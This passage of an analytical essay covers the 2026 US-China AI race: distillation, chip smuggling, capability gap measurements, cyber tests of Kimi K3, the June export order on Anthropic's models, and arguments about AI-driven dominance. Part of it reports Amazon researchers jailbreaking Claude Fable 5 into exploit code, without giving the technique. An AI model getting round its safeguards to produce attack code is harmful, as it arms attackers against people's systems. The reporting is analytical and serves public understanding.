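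Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, may be the most important channel. It has become more useful as models have begun to work as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own. A model learns more from a record of how a stronger model explores a large program, tests a repair and tries again after a failure than from the finished code. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), by the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (祁 2026), gives the best-known figures. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, disclosed that teams linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude. In September it reported similar activity on a larger scale.

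Those figures come from Anthropic's own investigation, and the Chinese companies have not confirmed all the details. Anthropic also has a commercial interest. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that the company blames unauthorised distillation for the narrowing gap and asks for tighter export controls. But chip controls don't stop a company from sending questions to an American model. Developers can block suspicious accounts and hide their models' detailed reasoning. The government can also limit who may use a model, as it did with two models in June 2026.

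Theft is harder to measure, and so is hiring, since engineers take what they know with them when they change jobs. Company security and criminal law matter most here. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing the company's AI secrets to benefit China. The chip rules affect hiring by barring Americans without a licence from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, but they don't stop a Chinese AI researcher from returning home.

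### Smuggled, rented and Chinese-made chips

Many chips have reached China despite the controls. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that China has received restricted Nvidia chips that use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 and its supporting equipment, that would be roughly a million chips. Smuggling estimates are uncertain, and this one comes from a single firm. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that members of Congress are examining whether officials mishandled an investigation into chip diversion in Singapore.

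Renting chips abroad was simpler and, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) points out, often legal before November 2026. The new rule quickly disrupted these rentals. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled by early December. It expects Chinese companies to train more of their models at home and to use data centres abroad to run them for customers.

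In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) reports that the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of June 2026, the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers pay to use AI models. Popularity there depends partly on price, so its ranking is evidence that Chinese chips can train a useful model, but weaker evidence that they can train a leading one.

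Software is another obstacle. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, said in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that Chinese AI chips often use different software systems, so developers lose time adapting their models to each one. American controls on memory and chipmaking machines also limit how many good chips Chinese factories can produce.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

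When the controls began in 2022, some experts put the American lead at three years or more. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) says the lead shrank to months after DeepSeek's success in early 2025, and seemingly to weeks when Kimi K3 appeared. Chinese models were most of a year behind according to other measurements from the same period.

Some of these measures compare scores. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines results from several tests into one index. Its *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open-weight models, both Chinese, six points behind the leading American model in April. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Kimi K3 within three points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at about a third of the cost per task. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites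 figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, a market research group, showing that the gap had averaged 10 to 15% over the previous year.

Government testers measure the gap in time instead. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American agency, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on mathematics, science, software, abstract reasoning and cyber skills. By its estimate, the first American model to reach the same overall capability was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier (CAISI, 2026). AISI made a similar comparison for open-weight models, but only on cyber skills.

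| 2026 | Measured by | Chinese model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| April | Artificial Analysis | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro | 6 index points |
| June | Bloomberg Intelligence | Best Chinese models | 6% |
| July | AISI, cyber skills only | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| July | Artificial Analysis | Kimi K3 | 3 index points |
| October | Bloomberg Intelligence | Best Chinese models | About 3% |
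| December | Artificial Analysis, new tests | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 18 index points |

The results depend heavily on who chooses the tests. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek published, though CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that the company admitted to a lag of three to six months. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and kept some private, so developers could not have trained on those questions. V4 Pro scored 44% on a private software test, against 78% for the best American model, and 74% on a well-known public one, against 81%.

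A small difference in scores can also hide a large difference in capability. CAISI's method estimates both each model's ability and each task's difficulty. It rated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. On this scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead means about 14 times the odds.

| Chance that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task | Chance that GPT-5.5 solves it | Difference in percentage points |
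|---|---|---|
| 98% | 99.9% | 2 |
| 90% | 99% | 9 |
| 50% | 93% | 43 |
| 5% | 43% | 38 |

Two models can score almost the same on a test that is mostly easy for both, yet far apart on a test with harder questions. A 3% gap in scores and an eight-month lag can therefore both be correct.

Measuring the lag in months can also mislead, because the gap in capability that a month represents depends on how fast the leader improves. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. If all leading American models had sped up that much, the same eight-month lag would represent nearly twice as large a gap in capability. The lag also jumps with each release, and all of these comparisons leave out unreleased models.

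### Kimi K3 on harder tasks

How Kimi K3 compares with American models depends heavily on the type of task. In one set of public tests, it beat the best American models at building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 12 tests on which K3 beat Claude Fable 5, out of the 35 for which Moonshot published results.

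British and American government testers found a much larger gap in cyber skills. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether Kimi K3 could turn 41 known flaws in web-browser software into working attacks. It made partial progress on many but never gained full control of the target, while the leading American models did so on an average of 20. The testers also gave it a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models finished in six or seven.

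Small differences in reliability at each step lead to large differences in success on long tasks. If each of the 32 steps had the same chance of success, a model would need about 93% reliability per step to complete one attack in ten, and nearly 99% to complete six or seven in ten. AISI found the same pattern with GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, which was four months behind on short cyber tasks and almost seven months behind on long attacks.

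The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weak cyber results. American developers train their public models to refuse many requests for help with attacks, so a model trained on their answers would learn less about hacking than about programming. Kimi K3 was still capable enough to be dangerous, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks and it could break into a small, poorly defended network by itself. The simulated network had no active defenders. The testers had also switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results don't show what the public versions of those models would do.

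### Did the gap grow after July?

In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could lag American ones by up to nine months, and linked this to export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Qi notes that Epoch AI, a research group, has found an average lag of about seven months over the past few years, and sometimes only four. A nine-month lag would be slightly longer than usual.

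The index scores changed more sharply. In early December Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, had 47. Much of this change came from the test itself, because Artificial Analysis had added harder reasoning problems, real software engineering and more private questions in late October. The same Kimi model ranked fourth in the world on the old version and twelfth on the new one. Qi thinks the new tests reveal a gap that the old ones hid, which is plausible given the results on private tests and long attacks. American companies also released stronger models in the autumn. The gap has probably grown since July, but much less than the index suggests.

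### Computing power and adoption

The United States and China together hold roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power. In a 2025 Epoch AI survey of AI supercomputers, the United States had about 75% of the computing power and China about 15%. The survey covered only a fraction of the world's AI chips and could easily have missed smuggled or secret ones, so the Chinese share is especially uncertain.

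The two countries are probably closer in adoption. Microsoft estimated that 28.3% of people in the United States used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 16.3% worldwide. China's official internet registry counted 515 million users in June 2025, or 36.5% of the population. The two estimates use different methods, so they can't establish which country is ahead. Neither measures how much companies have reorganised their work around AI, which matters more in Ding's theory.

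Developers in many countries use Chinese models because they are cheap. In the month to early October 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on the marketplace OpenRouter. It processed about 85 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. But OpenRouter is only one marketplace, and its figures leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly.

### Do the controls preserve a lead or speed up substitution?

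The best evidence that the controls hold China back comes from Chinese companies and experts. Companies would have had little reason to smuggle chips or rent them abroad if domestic ones had been as good. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, also says China still has to catch up in high-end chips.

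The shortage may also be getting worse. Developers train agents by having them attempt huge numbers of tasks in real or simulated software and rewarding the attempts that succeed. Qi argues that this uses more and more computing power, so the reductions in computing power that Chinese companies achieved in earlier stages of training will not be enough.

Critics point out that China caught up most quickly while the controls were in force, and argue that scarcity pushed Chinese companies to become more efficient. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. By shutting Nvidia out, the controls also gave Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought better American chips. In 2025 the Chinese government itself told companies to avoid some of the weaker chips that Nvidia was still allowed to sell them.

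The narrowing gap is weak evidence that the controls failed. China already had a stock of chips when the period began, and it then used slower versions from Nvidia as well as smuggled and rented chips. As with CoCom and Soviet computing, nobody knows how far Chinese models would have come with unlimited access. Beijing had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal by 2015, so it would have supported its own chip industry without the controls. But the controls made that policy more urgent and removed that industry's main competitor.

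Both sides could be right about different periods. Controls can slow China for several years while it lacks good substitutes, but leave the United States with less influence once China can make its own chips. Allowing sales of the H200 has the opposite effects, keeping some Chinese customers dependent on Nvidia but giving them more computing power now.

A lead of a few years matters more if AI speeds up AI research. Qi notes that American companies are starting to benefit from this and are making their models harder to distil, so the once fairly constant lag of Chinese models could begin to grow.

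Some of China's progress also depends on American progress. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what Chinese companies can do with their own chips, talent and data from what they get through smuggling, distillation and espionage. If American companies slowed down to work on safety, their Chinese rivals would have less to copy and might not keep catching up as quickly. The United States could rely less on this effect as Chinese chips and research improve.

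## The June 2026 order that cut off foreign users of two American models

Limits on chip exports can take years to hold a rival back. In June 2026 the US government used a much faster method, ordering Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two most advanced models. Within hours nobody could use them, including Americans and citizens of allied countries. The order lasted 18 days, but it made other governments ask how far they could rely on AI that Washington can switch off.

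### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations to help them defend computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an Anthropic source who said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

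A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person in any country could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

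On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos again. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that there were more than 100 of these partners, all American companies or federal agencies. The government withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company was still coordinating with the government on restoring Mythos to its other partners, including foreign ones. Washington therefore kept some influence over who could use Mythos after the order ended.

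### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick wrote in his letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to a Reuters story in Dawn. The jailbreak made this concern more urgent. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that officials also feared a group linked to China had already gained access to Mythos.

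Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow and the flaws it revealed minor and already known. The company argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted it to use a transparent process set out in law.

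Anthropic later reported that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and China's Kimi K2.7. If so, withdrawing Fable did not deny China anything the jailbreak had exposed. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, and the government has not published its own evidence. The government still had reason to worry about a more powerful jailbreak. By Anthropic's account, the underlying model could find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled experts, and the company expected someone to eventually find a jailbreak that defeated the safeguards much more broadly.

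Politics may have played a part too. Earlier in the year the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, thinks the government may have wanted to stop everyone from using Fable, Americans included, and used export controls because they were available. If so, the harm to allies was a side effect of a domestic dispute.

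The two sides settled after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models for testing.

### Is using a model an export?

The letter relied on two legal powers. A 2018 law lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach foreign military intelligence.

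That regulation concerns a specific list of countries, whereas the order covered every foreigner. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this unprecedented. It also cites three opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014, in which the department said that using software remotely does not count as an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought the department lacked that power.

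Fable's users get answers to their questions but never receive the model's parameters. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests the government could reply that users can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. But under the regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code, the form a computer runs, isn't an export, even though an engineer can laboriously work out the source code from it. By the same logic, the possibility of distillation wouldn't make an answer from Fable an export.

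Members of Congress sent the department a letter asking whether it had given the legally required public notice (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, and the government withdrew it a week later. The November rule on rented computing power largely avoids this legal problem because it requires a licence to export the chips themselves.

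### How a service differs from a machine

A closed AI model stays on computers that its developer controls or rents, and customers use it over the internet, so the developer's government can take it away from an ally in an afternoon. By contrast, Germany could not have disabled the battleship Dingyuan from Berlin after selling it to China. CoCom could block further computer sales to the Soviet Union, but it couldn't switch off the computers already in Moscow. The McMahon Act ended American nuclear cooperation with Britain, but British scientists kept what they had learned.

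The order cut off American allies too. The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). NATO also lost access. Woodward and Rogoyski note that most customers had no contractual remedy, because the law required Anthropic to stop the service.

The immediate damage was probably small. Shamir points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers comparable to Fable, was still available, and that European governments had not yet built American models deeply into their administration. The risk grows with adoption. In Ding's theory, a country gains most from a technology by reorganising its economy around it, but doing so with a foreign service also leaves it most exposed if that service stops.

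Woodward and Rogoyski are most concerned about cyber defence. Attackers can use open-weight models, or reach closed ones through false accounts, while a law-abiding hospital or power company in an allied country loses its best tool for finding flaws. They add that most successful attacks still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software, so losing a frontier model matters less today than it may in a few years.

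The order also hurt the United States. American customers lost the models, and *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser 2026) reports that up to 70% of the technical staff at leading American AI companies were born abroad. Anthropic could hardly have kept developing its models if many of its engineers couldn't use them. This made a long ban unlikely. But if companies learn to verify nationality quickly, a future government could cut off only the foreigners it chose, with much less harm to its own country.

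### What dependent states can do

Most countries have no company that builds frontier models. Their options vary enormously in cost.

| Option | Rough cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement guaranteeing access | Political concessions | The producing state can break it |
| Running models on domestic hardware | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Needs a model the state can hold a copy of |
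| Adapting an open-weight model | Less than $10 million a model, plus hardware | Future models may not be open |
| Pooling computing power | €30 billion for the EU's plan | Slow, and still needs foreign chips |
| Training a frontier model | $3–5 billion for a large cluster of chips, plus staff and power | Costs rise every year |

The cost estimates, except the one for the EU's plan, come from Woodward and Rogoyski, who describe them as uncertain and recommend combining several of the cheaper options.

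They want any access agreement to include published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exceptions for allies. These terms would help against a hasty or careless order, but they would not solve the commitment problem, because the United States could still break its word in a crisis. Agreements also require concessions. The United Arab Emirates secured a framework for a huge American-backed data centre campus, but had to accept American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

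Dependent states could make a cut-off more damaging to the United States. Shamir suggests that Europe host more of the data centres that American companies need, and work with Japan, South Korea and other countries that supply parts of the chip industry. Hosting would give Europe some bargaining power, but the models would still be subject to American law. The June order applied to the company wherever its servers were.

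A state can protect itself more directly by running models on its own hardware. Since American developers rarely let customers hold copies of their best models, this usually means using open-weight ones. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store these models' parameters now, buy enough chips to run them, and practise switching to them. Large models need a lot of equipment, and Moonshot recommends linking at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3.

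The best open-weight models are Chinese, so relying on them partly replaces dependence on Washington with dependence on Beijing. China can't switch off a model that others have already downloaded, but it could stop its companies from publishing the next one. The United States might interfere too, since reports in July said it was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Open-weight models are good substitutes for the American ones in much office work and programming, but Kimi K3's weak results on cyber tasks suggest they are less useful to the cyber defenders who most need a frontier model.

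Almost no state can train a competitive model. Better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of capability about every eight months, so after three years it takes less than a twentieth as much. A determined government can therefore match an old model at modest cost, but by then the leaders will have better ones. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state except the United States and China is on a credible path to independent frontier capability.

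Britain has excellent researchers and one of the world's main AI testing institutes, but its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts of power, while a single cluster for training a frontier model draws 130 to 180. The British government aims for domestic computing power, testing and specialised models, and does not claim to seek parity with the leaders.

Governments can also regulate foreign models. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, studied the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer. They looked for rules on assessing risks, testing models, prohibiting dangerous uses and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the 20 had rules in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions were binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally required a developer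 to have its model evaluated.

Such rules address the harm a foreign model might do, so they would not have restored access in June. The testing bodies that Schwab and colleagues describe could still help by showing a government which tasks a fallback model can handle, but almost none of them has the power to act on its findings.

### What governments have done since

French President Emmanuel Macron raised the problem at a G7 meeting five days after the order. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) describes talks about supplying advanced models through "trusted partners". The EU also negotiated directly with the White House.

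On 30 July the European Commission invited companies to bid for up to seven "gigafactories", large computing centres for training and running AI. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) reports that each would have at least 100,000 advanced chips and that together they would more than double the EU's AI computing power. The Commission and member states would pay €10 billion and hope to attract €20 billion from private investors. Only about €1 billion had been committed at that point, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026).

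The EU had planned such centres before June, and the order made the project more urgent. The Commission wants them running by mid-2028, according to Andrei Stan's *7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație* (2026). Together, the seven would have at least 700,000 chips, while a single American site, Colossus 2, already had about 550,000 in 2026. European electricity can also cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China. The centres could give Europe a useful reserve of computing power, but the chips would still come from American companies, and Washington already controls their export.

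The US government has moved towards controlling access before a model's release. On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would offer its next models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have agreed to let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems. These arrangements can keep a model from foreigners without the disruption of withdrawing it, and allies may find them harder to contest because they never had access.

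### Does this control strengthen the United States?

Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, compares American control of frontier models to China's control of magnets and Iran's position on the Strait of Hormuz. Allied leaders had to ask Washington for access to a private company's product, a form of power few hegemons have had. The United States could restore access selectively to reward governments that limit their ties with China. It doesn't seem to have done so in June, when the known concessions came from Anthropic, not from foreign governments.

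Froman also thinks using this power could push other countries towards their own models or Chinese ones. Graylin and Rosenwasser are more certain that it will. They point out that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised it as a model without borders. The city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen a day later, and the Japanese developer Sakana promoted its own model as free from the risk of export controls.

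These releases are weak evidence that customers left. Large models take a long time to train, so the order can have affected only when these were released and how they were advertised. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of use on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of use among its top models in 2026. But much of that growth came before June, and low prices explain a good deal of it.

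Satellite navigation is a better guide to the long run. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and even after that it could deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this possibility was enough to make Europe build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Galileo did not begin service until 2016, so Europe still depended on GPS for many years after deciding to build an alternative.

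American leverage also depends on how far ahead American models are. If foreign models are nearly as good, customers can switch easily and a cut-off does little harm, but the harm grows as the gap widens. The lead seems to have grown since July, so the threat of a cut-off is probably stronger now than when Washington carried it out. This control probably strengthens the United States for the next few years, especially if Washington rarely uses it, because repeated use would give even close allies a reason to pay for worse models.

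To leave the American system completely, a country would need non-American chips as well as non-American models. Europe's gigafactories will not provide those chips. A country could run Chinese models on Chinese chips, but it would then rely on Beijing for the next generation of both.

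## Could a lead in AI make one state dominant?

Washington can pressure an ally by switching off the ally's AI service, but the ally can still refuse to comply. Some people who work on AI think that a large enough lead would leave other states no choice. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a decisive strategic advantage in 2014. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes a definition in which an actor has such an advantage if its technology and other strengths would let it "achieve complete world domination". A hegemon has much less power, since other states can ally against it or build up their own strength. The United States fell far short of a decisive strategic advantage even when it had an atomic monopoly, because it couldn't make Stalin give up Eastern Europe.

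*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sets out the argument that a lead in AI could make one state dominant. In this argument, AI systems take over most of the work of AI research, which then speeds up. A state with a small lead has better AI systems doing this research than its rivals, so its lead widens. It uses that lead to develop weapons or an economy so far ahead that its rivals can neither catch up nor resist.

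The argument can fail at any of these points. AI might speed up research equally everywhere, or a state might get far ahead in AI without gaining a weapon it could safely use. The argument also fails if the leading state cannot control its own AI. Amadori and colleagues describe a second group of experts who expect progress to be just as rapid but think nobody could control a superintelligence, so no state would win the race.

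### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR's staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power and staffing. They estimate that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), making about two years' worth of progress at the earlier rate in one year.

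METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, without AI Anthropic would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before, rather than 1.9 times. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change.

The estimate is fragile, however. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Most of the tests have clear right answers, which much real research lacks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

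Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), by contrast, found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Google's internal index of AI capability had risen steadily, and humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The new Gemini model scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more computing power and investment.

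A month later, DeepMind's new head credited Gemini's recent gains partly to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI, according to DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026) ("Why is Gemini suddenly good again?"). An executive's remark is weaker evidence than a measured trend, though the company's situation may also have changed since the report. AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic, but it is unclear by how much or whether the same is happening elsewhere.

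It is harder to say whether the acceleration will compound. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if it does, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, though she calls the extrapolation naive. The pace will keep rising only if each improvement in AI speeds up research more than the remaining problems slow it down. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but one year of faster progress can't establish that the acceleration will sustain itself.

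### When a faster pace widens the lead

Suppose a follower is eight months behind at the old pace of progress, and only the leader speeds up, to 1.9 times that pace. After a year, the follower is about 19 months behind by the same measure. If the follower speeds up just as much, the gap stays at eight months of old-pace progress, which the follower can now cover in little more than four months. The lead widens only if the leader keeps most of the acceleration to itself.

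A leader that sells its best models loses some of its lead, because foreign researchers can use those models to speed up their own work. It can keep more of its lead by using new models internally for months before releasing them, or by limiting who may use them. The follower also needs enough chips to run many automated researchers and their experiments, so chip controls could matter more as AI does more of the research.

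Amadori and colleagues quote an investor pitch in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead "for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Anthropic was raising money, so it had an obvious reason to say this. It is too early to test the forecast fully, but Chinese developers were still close enough in mid-2026 to cast doubt on it, even if the gap has grown since.

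### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A state could also become dominant without threatening anyone, by growing much faster than other states. Tom Davidson of Forethought developed this argument in 2025. In recent history, the output of leading economies has grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between their economies doesn't change, so being first brings only a limited advantage.

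Davidson thinks growth could speed up once AI and robots can do nearly all cognitive and physical work. At present, a country can't quickly turn extra output into more workers. With AGI, it could use that output to build more chips and robots, which would produce still more output, and the economy would grow faster as it got larger.

Imagine two states on the same growth path, one six months behind the other. If both grow at a steady 30% a year, compounded continuously, the leader always produces about 1.16 times as much as the follower. But suppose the leader's output at time t, measured in years, is 1/(T − t), where T is a fixed future date. The follower's output is then 1/(T + 0.5 − t).

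| Time before T | Leader's growth rate at that moment | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 20% a year | 0.20 | 0.18 | 1.1 |
| 1 year | 100% a year | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 200% a year | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 year | 1,000% a year | 10.00 | 1.67 | 6.0 |

The follower is never more than six months behind, but that lag eventually produces an enormous difference in output. Davidson applies the same type of equation to countries that start at different sizes. A smaller economy is in effect further back on the same curve, so a large country can pull away from a small one even if both get AGI on the same day.

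Output can't become infinite at T, so the formula can hold only until growth reaches some limit. Davidson thinks output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with the vast majority of it. He considers growth that fast plausible and thinks doubling times of weeks may eventually be possible, though he acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

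Countries that trade freely grow as one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if all other countries had the same technology and traded with each other, they would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

Davidson thinks the United States could reach that point through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The estimate roughly works if American output rises eightfold relative to everyone else's, since a 25% share can't itself rise eightfold. But Britain later lost much of its lead, which makes it an imperfect precedent. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so as a bloc they wouldn't need such a rise.

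No country can make everything it needs. If the United States cut itself off, it would have to recreate the knowledge of firms such as ASML before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson replies that the country could separate gradually or accept a temporary loss. Even if a sudden break cut everyone's output to a third, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half. The threat of a break might also help it win better terms of trade.

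He takes imitation more seriously. Copying helped Japan and later China grow faster than the United States. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 reasoning model in 2024 made similar systems much easier to build, even though the company didn't publish the model. Foreign engineers can also take apart any robot or chip they manage to buy.

The leading state's companies would have strong reasons to spread the technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn a great deal by helping, say, a German manufacturer build robots in its existing plants. If several American companies competed for that business, German firms might keep much of the profit. They would also have the robots, which could build more robots in Germany.

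To prevent this, the leading state would have to block profitable sales and accept slower growth at home to gain a larger share later. Davidson doubts that the United States is coordinated enough to do so, and thinks many Americans would object to impoverishing other democracies. He thinks it is more likely that the United States and its allies would jointly exclude authoritarian countries, or that a small group would seize power and use obedient AI systems to enforce the policy. Current American policy is far from this, since the United States still allows some AI chips to go to China.

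Even a successful leader might not stay ahead. Once it reached the limits of technology and resources, its growth would slow and other countries could catch up. Davidson thinks it could avoid this by claiming resources in space while still ahead, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could take nearly all of those resources or only about 60%. In the second case, expanding into space would make its lead permanent but not larger.

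Davidson concludes that a country could outgrow the rest of the world if it had more than half of world output, accepted short-term losses, acted as one and stopped others from copying it. He is unsure whether any country could meet the last condition. The growth model is simple and fairly convincing if AGI can automate physical work. The weakest part of the argument is the expectation that a government could keep such profitable technology at home for long.

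### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

Davidson leaves aside the possibility that other states would use force to stop the leader. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the military case in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which started much of the current debate. Amadori and colleagues quote his view that a lead of "mere months could be decisive" if AI rapidly improves itself, because the leader could have much more capable systems while its rivals' systems were still roughly human-level.

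He expected a state with superintelligence to have superhuman hackers, billions of drones and factories run by robots. Better sensors could find an enemy's weapons, and the factories could build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. He concluded that the advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". Once an American victory was clear, he wanted the United States to offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for limits on the spread of the technology. China would then have no way to enforce that promise, an extreme case of the commitment problem.

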